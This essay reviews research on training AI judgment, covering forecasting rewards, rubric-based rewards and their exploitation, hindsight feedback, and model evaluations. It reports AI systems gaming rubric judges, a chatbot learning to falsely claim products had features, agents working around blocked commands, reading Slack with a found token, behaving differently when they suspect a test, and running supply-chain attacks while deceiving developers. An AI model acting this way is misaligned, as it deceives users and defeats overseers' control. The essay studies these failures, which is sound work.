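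By July, the Forecasting Research Institute had reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. The leading system, from Cassi AI, also ranked slightly ahead of the superforecasters on questions from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. Those questions often concern unusual events, and in April the superforecasters had led the nearest AI on them by 80.3 to 75.8, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026).

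Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters last made predictions for the test in 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in human superforecasters, but the objection is sound, and the institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The institute plans a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026.

A second problem is that forecasters on market questions are given the current market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested by August, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters, had reliably beaten that price. People and machines could therefore be scoring about the same on these questions partly because both stay close to the market price.

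More direct evidence came on 5 September 2026, when an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time (Hindustan Times, *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). Other AI systems came second and fifth. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, had already compared recent tournament results to exhibition matches because they weren't strict head-to-head contests. The best AI systems now seem about as good as the best human forecasters on short-term questions, and it's unclear which are ahead.

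These systems provide only limited evidence about training on forecasting outcomes. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* explains that the most successful tournament systems up to that point had combined ordinary language models with special tools for gathering information. As far as Mantic knew, nobody had explicitly trained those models to forecast. (Mantic sells forecasts, as do FutureSearch and Preseen, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*.)

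That may be evidence that general training, including on mathematics and code, carries over to foresight. If so, it counts against the premise that such gains are too weak. But the general models also had better pretraining. Lee and colleagues note that in the 2024 results, before reasoning models were common, forecasting accuracy rose with estimated pretraining compute. The tools also matter. *Tetlock Among the Machines* argues that AI judgment is generally worse than human judgment, but that AI can compensate with research that would take a person a week.

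### What forecasting questions leave out

Training questions have to be ones that can be answered soon. The training and test questions in *Future-as-Label* looked days to several weeks ahead, and those used by Afifi and colleagues looked 7 to 90 days ahead. Nobody knows how well the resulting skill extends to forecasts over decades. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* suggests testing this by having an AI with no knowledge of modern events forecast decades that have already passed. This would be a useful test, but the AI would know much less than current models.

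The questions also need clear answers. *Future-as-Label* discards events whose outcome the second model can't determine with high confidence. A developer could train a model to predict whether a hospital's server will be offline on Friday, but probably not whether an outage will weaken patients' trust in the hospital. Discarding unclear cases makes the reward more reliable but also removes many of the consequences that people disagree about.

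Catastrophes are too rare to provide many examples, and the Brier score barely rewards a model for distinguishing a small risk from none. If a disaster has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening, a forecast of zero worsens the expected score by only 0.001², or one millionth. Saying 60% when the true chance is 50% worsens it by 0.01, which is 10,000 times as much. Yet if the disaster would take up a million hours of a hospital's work, a one-in-1,000 risk means an expected loss of 1,000 hours. The logarithmic score penalizes false certainty much more, but *Future-as-Label* limits forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%, so its model can't express a smaller risk.

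Past frequencies are a poor guide when something new is happening. Astral Codex Ten reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, by the end of the year. One such miss proves little, since 5% events happen, and the errors about AI may share a cause. But a developer would most want good foresight when something new is happening.

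The most important limit is that predicting an event differs from predicting the effects of one's own actions. Suppose hospitals usually install urgent updates when thieves are already attacking them. A good forecaster would then correctly predict more break-ins in weeks with urgent updates. An agent that used this forecast to decide whether to update would wrongly conclude that updating causes break-ins.

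Conditional forecasts, which start with "if", don't remove this difficulty, because they can also reflect the circumstances in which people choose an action. Astral Codex Ten reports that, about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on ordinary conditional questions than on unconditional ones. A forecaster could try to separate cause from circumstance by making many conditional forecasts that hold other factors fixed. At least one company does something like this, but there are no studies of how well it works.

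The training procedure also depends on this difference. One outcome can score four forecasts but not four different actions, because we observe only what followed from the action someone took. The Forecasting Research Institute is working around this limit with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can return to a saved position, change one decision and play on. This allows a direct test of causal forecasts, though predicting a game is much easier than predicting the world.

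### Whether better forecasters act more carefully

No published experiment seems to have tested whether training a model to forecast makes it act more prudently. The studies above measured the accuracy and calibration of forecasts, and sometimes the profit from bets. In Turtel's 2025 study, a simulation using the model's forecasts earned $52 on bets costing $433. But the researchers' rules determined every bet, so the result shows that the forecasts contained useful information, but not how the model would have used them.

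The closest evidence comes from an early version of *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, which reports that training an 8-billion-parameter model on forecasting questions also reduced its false answers on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. A model that is more honest about what it doesn't know might also be more careful with a live server. It might equally state the risk correctly and carry on, as many models do when they notice that a question can't be answered but answer it anyway.

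Other changes in behavior are ambiguous. Afifi's agent attempted 3.8 searches per question before training and 2.25 afterwards. The researchers consider this a sign of discipline because the trained agent repeated fewer fruitless searches. But an agent that has learned to stop searching sooner could miss a warning in a server's manual.

Forecasting skill can support risky behavior as well as caution. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months of trading on a prediction market. Good forecasts presumably helped, but making that much from $35 also requires taking large risks.

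The rewards in these studies don't depend on what a model does with its forecast, so this training wouldn't correct an agent that predicts an action will crash a server and takes that action anyway.

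## Training on rubrics, reward models and simulated consequences

A forecasting reward scores a model's predictions, but the hospital's agent also needs feedback on its decisions. Developers who can't wait for a decision's outcome can score the decision immediately, using a substitute for the outcome such as a person's preference, a checklist, an answer key or a simulation. The fourth premise of the argument about judgment is that none of these substitutes is reliable enough.

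The oldest of these methods is the reward model. To train judgment with one, a developer could have people compare plans for the hospital's server. This assumes that people can tell from reading a plan how well it will turn out, and that the reward model's scores stay accurate for plans unlike the ones people compared. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) object in *Rubrics as Rewards* that reward models tend to rely too much on superficial features such as length and formatting. In Yin's experiments, a reward model improved open-ended answers far more than a verifier did, though only as measured by a judge's preference.

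### Scoring against a checklist

A rubric makes the standard explicit. The method that Gunjal and colleagues tested on medical and science questions goes like this:

1. A strong language model reads a question and a good reference answer, and writes a list of criteria, between seven and eight on average. It labels each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.
2. The model in training writes 16 answers to the question.
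3. A cheaper model, the judge, decides which criteria each answer meets.
4. GRPO compares the 16 rewards and updates the model as usual.

The reward is the share of the total weight that an answer earns,

$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where *c*ⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion *j* and 0 if it doesn't. The weights *w*ⱼ are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. With only one criterion, such as a correct final answer, this is ordinary RLVR.

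One of the medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too quickly is risky. An answer that applied the formula correctly to the patient's data but recommended all 780 units, about five times the reference dose, would still meet criteria worth 1.7 out of a total weight of 5.3, or 32% of the reward.

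When a rubric adds up points, good features can make up for a dangerous one. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead use gates to train a model that builds web applications. An application that fails when it runs gets a reward of at most 0.1, however many of the requested features it has, and only a working one goes on to the rubric. The judge also points to the code that probably caused each failure, so training can discourage those tokens more strongly than the rest. The model's pass rate on one benchmark was 14 points higher after reinforcement learning. Building web applications is a skill, but a gate would suit judgment too. For example, a developer could give no reward to any plan that exceeds the agent's authority, whatever its other merits.

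Training on rubrics improves results, but the size of the gain depends on the comparison. In the first version of their paper, in July 2025, Gunjal and colleagues reported a relative gain of up to 28% over training on a simple rating from 1 to 10. They measured this on HealthBench-1k, a set of 1,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. In the later conference version, they reported gains of up to 31% on the full HealthBench and 7% on a multiple-choice science test. In a further experiment, they trained on other HealthBench conversations and separated the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer.

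| What the judge's reward was based on | Score on HealthBench-1k (%) |
|---|---|
| A simple rating | 23.9 |
| A rating after comparison with the reference answer | 31.7 |
| A rubric written without the reference answer | 32.0 |
| A rubric written with the reference answer | 35.9 |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8 |

The rubric and the reference answer each add about 8 points on their own and 12 together. Much of the benefit therefore comes from giving the judge something to compare with, whether a rubric or a reference answer. HealthBench also grades with rubrics, which probably raises the scores of a model trained on them. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found almost no difference between a rubric judge and an ordinary reward model on general chat benchmarks. Its 7-billion-parameter model averaged 37.2 with the rubric judge and 37.3 with the reward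 model.

In Gunjal's main experiments, the best results came from letting the judge read the whole rubric and give one overall score, instead of adding up scores with fixed weights. The developer then doesn't have to choose the weights. But a language model whose priorities nobody has written down now decides how much each consideration matters, which is the part of judgment people agree on least.

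### A rubric for a decision memo

Suppose a developer wants the hospital's agent to write memos advising whether to install a security update tonight. The rubric below uses the same weights as the medical one. The last column gives the easiest way to satisfy a careless judge.

| The memo… | Weight | Part of judgment | What would pass by form alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| says that the update takes medication orders offline for an hour | 1.0 | Predicting consequences | Very little, because the memo has to contain the fact |
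| names the manager who must approve the interruption | 1.0 | Recognizing the limits of authority | Very little, if the judge knows the right name |
| discusses the risks of installing and of waiting | 0.7 | Predicting consequences | A stock list of pros and cons |
| states how confident it is | 0.7 | Knowing how sure one is | Any percentage |
| weighs harm to patients against the harm of a break-in | 0.7 | Weighing outcomes that differ in kind | A sentence saying that patients come first |
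| asks whether the hospital uses the flawed feature at all | 0.3 | Deciding whether the specification was right | The same question in every memo |
| avoids any irreversible step without a fallback | 0.9 | Predicting consequences | A promise to keep a backup |

The last five criteria are worth 3.3 of the 5.3 points, so a template that fits any update at any hospital could earn 62% of the reward. The first two are much harder to fake because they test whether the agent finds out what the update does and whom it has to ask. Training on them would be useful, but they work because the rubric's author already knew both answers.

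Now suppose that the printer the wards use for paper orders is broken tonight. An agent that notices this should advise waiting, because an hour offline would leave the nurses with no orders at all. If the author of the rubric didn't know about the printer, noticing it earns nothing. And if the memo that mentions the printer meets every criterion except the one about stating its confidence, it scores 4.6/5.3, or 87%, against 100% for a tidy memo that recommends going ahead. GRPO would make the worse memo more probable. (A Brier score could replace the criterion about confidence, but only for predictions whose outcomes the developer can look up.)

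Someone has to think of a mistake before they can write a criterion about it. When Gunjal and colleagues removed all the pitfall criteria from their rubrics in one experiment, the score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that models struggle to write effective pitfall criteria because anticipating the most common or serious failures often takes human intuition and expertise. Rubrics also tend to reward adding things. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), about 90% of the criteria in the custom rubrics required something to be present in the answer, and under 9% required something to be absent. For HealthBench, the figures were 76% and 22.5%. This balance is awkward for training judgment, because the right decision is often to leave something alone.

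### What happens when training pushes on a rubric

A model trained on a rubric for long enough will learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Yang, Guo and colleagues at Scale AI, a training-data company, measured this in *Rubric Dropout* (2026). They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on medical rubrics, using GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they gave the model questions from a harder part of HealthBench and had both GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade its answers. Sonnet is a stronger model that costs 20 times as much and was not used in the training.

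Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the training judge's score kept rising until it reached 72%. In a second run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell more than 21 points from its peak.

The stronger judge could also be wrong. Yang and colleagues reply that a judge that is too harsh by a constant amount would lower the whole curve, but couldn't make it fall while the other curve rose. They concede that this doesn't rule out a judge whose errors change with the model's style. The answers themselves support their reading, though. Late in training, they were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every answer to a science question reached the length limit. A criterion such as "well organized" appears in many rubrics, so a model that learns to open with a neat summary earns the reward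 on all of them.

Their remedy is to drop a random share of the criteria from the reward at every step. All 16 answers to a question are scored on the same criteria, so comparing them remains fair, but a trick that satisfies one criterion earns reward only when that criterion is in use. The company's Scale Labs blog, which presented the study on 10 September 2026, describes this as a one-line fix. The table compares training on the full rubric with training that dropped about half of it. All figures are percentages, and all except the best scores are averages over steps 400 to 600.

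| Measure | Medical, full rubric | Medical, half dropped | Science, full rubric | Science, half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward on the training questions | 98.0 | 97.6 | 94.8 | 95.7 |
| Stronger judge's best score at any step | 31.2 | 31.5 | 67.5 | 69.8 |
| Stronger judge's score late in training | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Criteria that only the training judge credited | 40.4 | 37.2 | 37.3 | 29.5 |

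Dropout slows the decline but does not stop it. On science questions, the score still fell by 16 points after its peak. The best scores are nearly the same with and without dropout, so a developer could do about as well by occasionally consulting a stronger judge and stopping training at the peak. Both remedies preserve what the rubric can teach, but neither can add a missing criterion, such as one about the broken printer.

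HealthBench's criteria for awareness of context bear more directly on judgment. The model trained on the full medical rubric met only 31% of these, its lowest share for any group of criteria. With half the rubric's criteria dropped during training, it met 44%. These figures come from a single run at a single point in training, and dropping 30% of the criteria instead of half gave only 34%. If the pattern is real, the parts of an answer that depend on the particular case are among the first to get worse when a model learns to score well with its judge.

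Randomly dropping criteria works less well when some are duplicates. If three criteria all ask for clear structure and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time (0.5³). Yang and colleagues also tried dropping similar criteria as a block, which removes the whole requirement half the time, and this worked better for every model they tested.

### Answer keys and hidden facts

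Judges are much more reliable when they can compare an answer with a correct one. In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2026) extended RLVR to university exam questions in 48 subjects, including law, psychology and philosophy. The questions were originally multiple choice, but the researchers removed the options, so a correct answer could be worded differently from the key and an exact match would often miss it. They used a "generative verifier", a language model that reads the question, the key and the last line of the response, and outputs 1 if the answer matches and 0 if it doesn't. To get a reward between 0 and 1, they used the probability that the verifier assigned to 1.

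The verifier they started from, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, agreed closely with GPT-4o and with people on which answers were right. They then trained a verifier a tenth of that size to imitate it. A 7-billion-parameter model answered 15.0% of the test questions correctly before training, 24.2% after training with exact matching and 31.2% after training with the small verifier. This method makes it possible to check answers in many more subjects. It still can't check the hospital's decision about whether to install an update tonight, because that decision has no answer key like the one for a law exam question.

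Other methods also depend on a reference answer but do without a judge. Jiang and colleagues reward a response for including keywords extracted from good answers in the right order, and for passing small programs that check its length and layout. With this reward, their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 39.8 on the chat benchmarks, higher than with either the reward model or the rubric judge. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains models on long reference answers such as mathematical proofs, in effect by favouring reasoning that makes the reference more probable. Keywords may capture much of what makes an answer good, but the success of the keyword reward is a little worrying because popular benchmarks may instead give a lot of credit for sounding right. A memo could mention downtime, the pharmacy and a fallback in the expected order and still recommend the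 wrong thing.

A developer can also rebuild a task so that it contains a fact to check. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) turns open-ended tasks into multiple-choice questions, which a program can mark once somebody has settled which option is best. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *From RLVR to RLSVR*, found a way to avoid even that. They based their training on a party game in which players try to identify a spy. For summaries of government reports, one round goes as follows:

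1. The program picks one of five players at random to be the spy. All five are copies of the model in training.
2. Four players get the whole report. The spy gets a version with a fifth of the text blanked out.
3. Every player writes a summary.
4. All five read the summaries and vote on who the spy is.
5. A voter earns a reward of 1 for naming the spy and 0 otherwise. A writer loses reward for attracting votes.

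The program chose the spy, so it can check every vote exactly. Suppose the spy gets three votes, another player gets two and the remaining three get none. With both strength settings in the formula at 1, the spy's reward is −2.5, the player with two votes gets −0.875 and the other three get +1.125 each. The rewards sum to zero, so a writer gains only by looking better informed than the rest.

Summaries and stories both improved. Ten doctoral students compared stories without knowing which model had written them. On one set of prompts, they preferred the trained 4-billion-parameter model's stories to the original model's 80% of the time. When GPT-4o judged the results, training on the game did about as well as training on rubrics scored by GPT-4o, which cost about $900 in fees. But gains from one version of the game didn't always carry over to other tasks. A model trained on the game with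 mathematics texts became worse at writing stories, winning only 41% of comparisons with the untrained model.

The name "self-verifiable" is slightly overstated. The program can verify whether a voter found the spy, but a writer's reward depends on how the other players voted, and Wang's own pseudocode labels that reward non-verifiable. Votes did follow quality in 100 test games for each task, where GPT-4o ranked the most suspected texts lowest.

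The same trick might help train foresight. A developer could give five agents the manual for the hospital's server, delete the warning about malformed messages from one copy, and have the agents guess whose test plan came from the incomplete manual. To escape suspicion, an agent would have to read warnings and act on them, which the first agent at the hospital failed to do. The program could verify which warning was missing, but not whether the warning mattered or whether a plan that followed it was any good. Agents might also learn to repeat every warning in the manual to prove they had read it.

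### Whether a judge can reward foresight it lacks

Wang and colleagues also object more generally that model judges cap the model in training at the judge's competence. Suppose the agent writes eight plans, and four of them would crash the server through a fault that the judge doesn't know about. The judge will score the plans on other grounds, and if the four bad ones happen to be shorter and clearer, they get positive advantages. Training can't favour a plan for avoiding the crash, because the reward doesn't depend on whether the server crashes.

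The cap is too low if taken literally, because a judge may recognize a good answer that it couldn't have produced. When Su and colleagues had the 72-billion-parameter model answer the exam questions itself, it got 22.6% right. A model a tenth of its size, trained on its verdicts, got 30.3%. The judge had the answer key, so this result shows how much extra information can help a judge rather than how well it criticizes unaided. The spy game is a closer test of unaided criticism, since the voters are no stronger than the writers. Playing it with mathematics texts raised the 4-billion-parameter model's score on the 2025 AIME from 6.7% to 20.0%, but that is only four more problems out of 30, and the voters who weren't spies had seen the full text.

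People often find it easier to criticize a plan than to write one. A reviewer may notice at once that a memo forgets the night shift, even if she would have forgotten it herself. Her criticism can therefore train a model to write better plans than her own first drafts. But although one flaw is enough to reject a plan, finding none doesn't show that the plan is safe. Training on her criticism should remove the mistakes she notices and leave the ones she misses, and rewarding high scores gives the model an incentive to shift toward the mistakes she misses.

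More judging won't necessarily help. A judge's random errors would mostly cancel out over many attempts, as luck does in forecasting, but a model can learn to exploit errors that consistently favor it. In Yang's experiments, nearly all the errors gave undeserved credit. On the medical questions, the training judge wrongly credited about 40% of the criteria late in training. On either subject, it missed criteria that an answer had met at most 3.1% of the time.

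The ceiling therefore depends less on the judge's ability than on the information it has. Giving the judge an answer key raises the ceiling, and for decisions the closest equivalent is knowledge of what happened afterward.

### Showing the judge what happened next

*RLHS*, a 2025 Princeton paper by Liang, Hu and colleagues, addresses a weakness in ordinary human feedback. A shopper who rates a chatbot right after the conversation is predicting how the purchase will turn out, so the chatbot can earn a high rating either by giving good advice or by making the shopper too optimistic. The researchers instead collect the rating after the consequences are known. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes harmful, so they simulate them.

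In their main experiment, a shopper wants a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and has three to choose from. Only the chatbot can see the products' specifications. Training works like this:

1. The chatbot answers the shopper's questions. The shopper is a larger language model.
2. The shopper buys one of the products or nothing.
3. The larger model simulates the outcome, for example by revealing that the television isn't 8K.
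4. The shopper compares two such episodes, including how they turned out, and picks the better one.
5. Training makes the chatbot's replies in the preferred episode more probable.

For comparison, the researchers trained other chatbots on choices that the shopper made before step 3. They measured the true value of each purchase on a fixed scale, where buying nothing scores 0 and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. For a product with the feature, the score is the lowest price at which the shopper could have got that feature, divided by the price paid. For example, a shopper who pays $1,000 for a television when an $800 one has the feature scores 0.8.

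With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose throughout training while the true value of the purchases fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim falsely that televisions were 8K. With simulated hindsight, satisfaction and true value rose together. The researchers then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
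|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

People using the chatbot trained on immediate feedback did worse on average than if they had bought nothing, yet they rated it slightly higher than the hindsight chatbot until they learned how their choices had turned out. This is direct evidence against relying on a reward model trained on first impressions, at least where the adviser knows more than the person it advises. The hindsight chatbot also did somewhat better on tests it hadn't trained for. On one set of tests for false statements, it averaged 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the untrained model and 0.43 for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback.

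The method answers part of the ceiling argument. Liang and colleagues argue mathematically that hindsight helps even if the simulated outcomes come from the chatbot's own model of the world. The simulator isn't given the sales talk, so exaggerating can't improve the outcome. The method therefore removes the incentive to mislead even if the judge knows no more than the chatbot.

Showing the judge simulated consequences before it scores an agent mainly corrects the agent's lack of concern for the outcome. Of the two agents that crashed the hospital's server, one foresaw the crash and gave it no weight. If the judge sees a simulated crash, an agent that ignores the crash loses reward. This works only for consequences that the simulation includes and people whose interests the judge considers, so an agent could still delete another department's logs without losing reward.

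The agent that failed to foresee the crash is harder to help this way. In the shop, the consequences were on a list of specifications, so simulating them meant little more than looking them up. But if the simulator has no information about the server's fault, it will show the judge a server that is still running, and the judge will approve the plan. The researchers say that a simple query may not capture complicated chains of cause and effect over a long period.

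### Practice in simulated worlds

In an essay for Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel imagines the model building the simulation itself, which he calls "dreaming". After working for a user, the model would write training environments that resemble the user's workplace, try out different strategies in them, and reinforce whatever worked. It might follow a week at the hospital with thousands of simulated weeks. Patel thinks dreaming could become a fourth way to turn computing power into ability, alongside pretraining, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. He calls the idea speculative, because the whole world is much harder to simulate than the game of Go.

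One objection is that a simulator can teach only the consequences it already includes. If the model fails to predict that a malformed message can crash this version of the server, the practice server it builds won't crash either. Repeated practice would then teach the model that live tests are safe. This is worse than no practice, because the model would become more confident without learning anything about the real server.

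The objection is right about missing facts but goes too far as a general rule. The rules of Go fit on a page, yet by playing the game, programs have learned a great deal that nobody wrote into those rules. A simulator has to contain how things work, but it doesn't have to contain every result. The model might have learned that the update takes an hour, that nurses give the evening medication at nine and that the wards rely on a printer when the system is down, without ever combining these facts. Simulating the evening a few hundred times could show what happens when all three coincide. Practice might also turn knowledge into habit. A model that can explain why one shouldn't experiment on a live server, but experiments on one anyway, could lose reward for it in simulation without harming anyone.

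Simulated practice helps more when the model knows how the place works. For software, it can often practice on an exact copy of the server, which crashes whenever the real one would. A hospital's night shift can't be copied, so the model would have to invent how the nurses behave when the screens go blank. A strategy that does well in the simulation may then be exploiting a mistake in that invention, just as a drug molecule may score well only because of an error in the calculation. Real evenings at the hospital would expose such mistakes, but the model could learn from only one evening a day.

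## Whether the gap is growing in current systems

People who say the gap between skill and judgment is widening may mean that models' judgment is getting worse, that it is improving more slowly than their skill, or that it is falling further below the level needed to use their skill safely. Suppose a model scores 40 for both skill and judgment, and needs a judgment score of 40 to use its skill safely. The table describes three hypothetical successors to this model.

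| Successor | Skill | Judgment | Judgment it needs | Has judgment got worse? | Has it fallen behind skill? | Does it fall short of the need? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 35 | 60 | Yes | Yes | Yes, by 25 |
| B | 70 | 55 | 50 | No | Yes | No |
| C | 60 | 65 | 80 | No | No | Yes, by 15 |

Successor C's judgment has improved by 25 points, more than its skill, but it still falls short because the added skill lets Successor C do much more damage. For example, the hospital's old agent might misjudge 10 jobs in 100, but each mistake wastes only one hour of staff time because the agent can only access a test machine. Its replacement misjudges only 2 jobs in 100, but it runs the whole network, so each mistake wastes 50 hours. The staff time lost per 100 jobs rises from 10 hours to 100.

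A developer can check whether judgment is getting worse by giving successive models the same test. Comparing how fast skill and judgment improve is harder, because they have no common unit and a score near 100% has little room to rise. Measuring a shortfall in judgment also requires estimating how much harm each mistake could do.

### How fast skill is growing

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has some of the best records of skill. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* summarizes AISI's first two years of results. Models' success rate on apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025, and their success rate on hour-long software tasks rose from below 5% to more than 40% over two years. The length of some cyber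 tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. In 2026, AISI reported that the doubling had sped up and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, tracks a similar quantity called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Any such measure becomes unreliable once models can complete most of the longest tasks in the set. It also depends on the test conditions. AISI found that raising an agent's computing limit changes how fast models appear to improve. It also found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, and undetected cheating can inflate scores.

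AISI's hardest test so far is Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The agent starts without a login and must gain control of the research department's Windows systems. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

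A jump from 0% to 100% probably exaggerates the change in skill, because small gains at each step of a long attack multiply. A configuration error also let the Astra models start further inside the network than AISI intended, and there were no security staff to respond to the attack. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports smaller differences on short tasks. Average success at finding and exploiting flaws was 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra, and the two scored about the same at evading detection (51% and 52%). Irregular also found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets.

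Automatic scores also overstate how much of a model's work people can use. METR has found that software maintainers would reject much of the AI-written code that passes automatic tests. A maintainer might reject a change because it duplicates an existing function or would make later changes harder. Some of these faults come from a lack of skill at meeting unwritten requirements, and others from a failure to foresee what the project will need.

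However, a difference between passing the tests and satisfying a maintainer doesn't show that the gap is growing. Suppose the share of attempts that pass rises from 40% to 80%, and maintainers accept half of the passing changes both times. The difference between the pass rate and the acceptance rate grows from 20 percentage points to 40, even though maintainers are just as likely to accept a passing change. To detect a decline in that likelihood, the same maintainers would have to review passing changes from several generations of models without knowing which model wrote them.

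### The same two models on both kinds of test

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are the most useful pair to compare, because testers have measured both skill and judgment in them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, covers several tests of whether an agent respects limits. OpenAI ran the tests of restrictions without its products' outer safeguards, so the results reflect the model's own tendencies.

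One test begins just after a second model has blocked the agent's command as unsafe. The agent can stop, look for a safer method, or try to get around the block. Another begins with a warning in the agent's environment, such as an access-denied error. OpenAI also took some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym and planted an extra secret string in a nearby system that the agent had no permission to attack. Other tests imitate office work with tools such as email and sales software. Their instructions are ambiguous, but every task can be completed safely.

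The table compares the two models, in percent. The first two rows measure skill, so higher is better. The rest measure failures of judgment, so lower is better. OpenAI ran all of the judgment tests except the last, which comes from AISI.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Took over the Zero Energy network | 0 | 100 |
| Found and exploited flaws in short tasks | 85 | 100 |
| Tried to get around a blocked command | 5 | 0 |
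| Worked around a warning | 64 | 19 |
| Attacked the planted system | 55.4 | 0 |
| Caused unintended harm in office work, without a written policy | 18.8 | 3.4 |
| Caused unintended harm in office work, with a written policy | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| Completed an unrequested attack on outside software | 6.3 | 29.2 |

Judgment improved along with skill in every row but the last, which is evidence against the claim that judgment is simply getting worse. Whether it improved more slowly than skill depends on which rows one compares. The Zero Energy result suggests that skill improved much more, but on the short tasks skill rose by 15 points, while attacks on the planted system fell by 55.

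The office results are also encouraging because Astra seems to follow most of the written policy without having to read it. The policy lists when an agent must stop and get the user's approval, such as before a purchase. Showing agents the policy more than halved Sol's failures but made little difference to Astra's.

An agent that did nothing would also score 0 on every test of restraint, so reading these results as restraint requires some evidence that Astra was still attempting the tasks. There is a little evidence that it was, since it solved 1.3% of the ExploitGym problems, which OpenAI chose for their difficulty, by legitimate means.

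Other measures moved in the same direction. When the search tool was broken, Sol's final message failed to disclose this ten times as often as Astra's. Of these tests, this is the closest to a test of abstention. Professional advice also improved, although the benchmark measures written answers rather than conduct. On HealthBench Professional, which scores answers to clinicians and adjusts for length, GPT-5.5 scored 51.8, GPT-5.6 Sol 60.5 and GPT-6 Astra 64.7.

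OpenAI also replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, with another model simulating the tools, and had a monitor flag misbehavior. A flag counted as serious if a reasonable user would probably not expect the action and would strongly object to it. Sol received 73 serious flags and Astra 34. In one case, a user had asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret token in a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages without asking.

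The fall from 73 to 34 is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't rule out a growing shortfall. Total harm would have gone up if Astra's average serious mistake did more than about twice as much damage as Sol's, and a count of flags doesn't measure damage. Astra also searched for credentials more often than Sol, a habit that becomes more dangerous as hacking skill improves.

The larger doubt is whether Astra behaves this well when it doesn't suspect a test. In the replayed tasks, its written reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Excluding those tasks made the reduction in serious flags slightly larger (57% instead of 53%), but this removes only the tasks where a model wrote down its suspicion. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such remarks in 41% to 51% of Astra's samples, depending on how much reasoning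 the model did. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehavior in its own tests were not substantial evidence either way.

### Attacks outside the scope of the task

The last row of the table comes from AISI's evaluation of Astra before its public release, whose set-up OpenAI describes in its system card. The agent works on a difficult cybersecurity problem, earlier attempts have failed, and internet access appears to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulate every tool's responses, so nothing the agent does reaches a real system.

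AISI tested whether the agent would attack targets on the simulated internet that were outside its task. It looked in particular for supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people install. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed such an attack in 6.3% of its runs and Astra in 29.2%. GPT-5.5, which AISI ran on a smaller set of tests, never completed one. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

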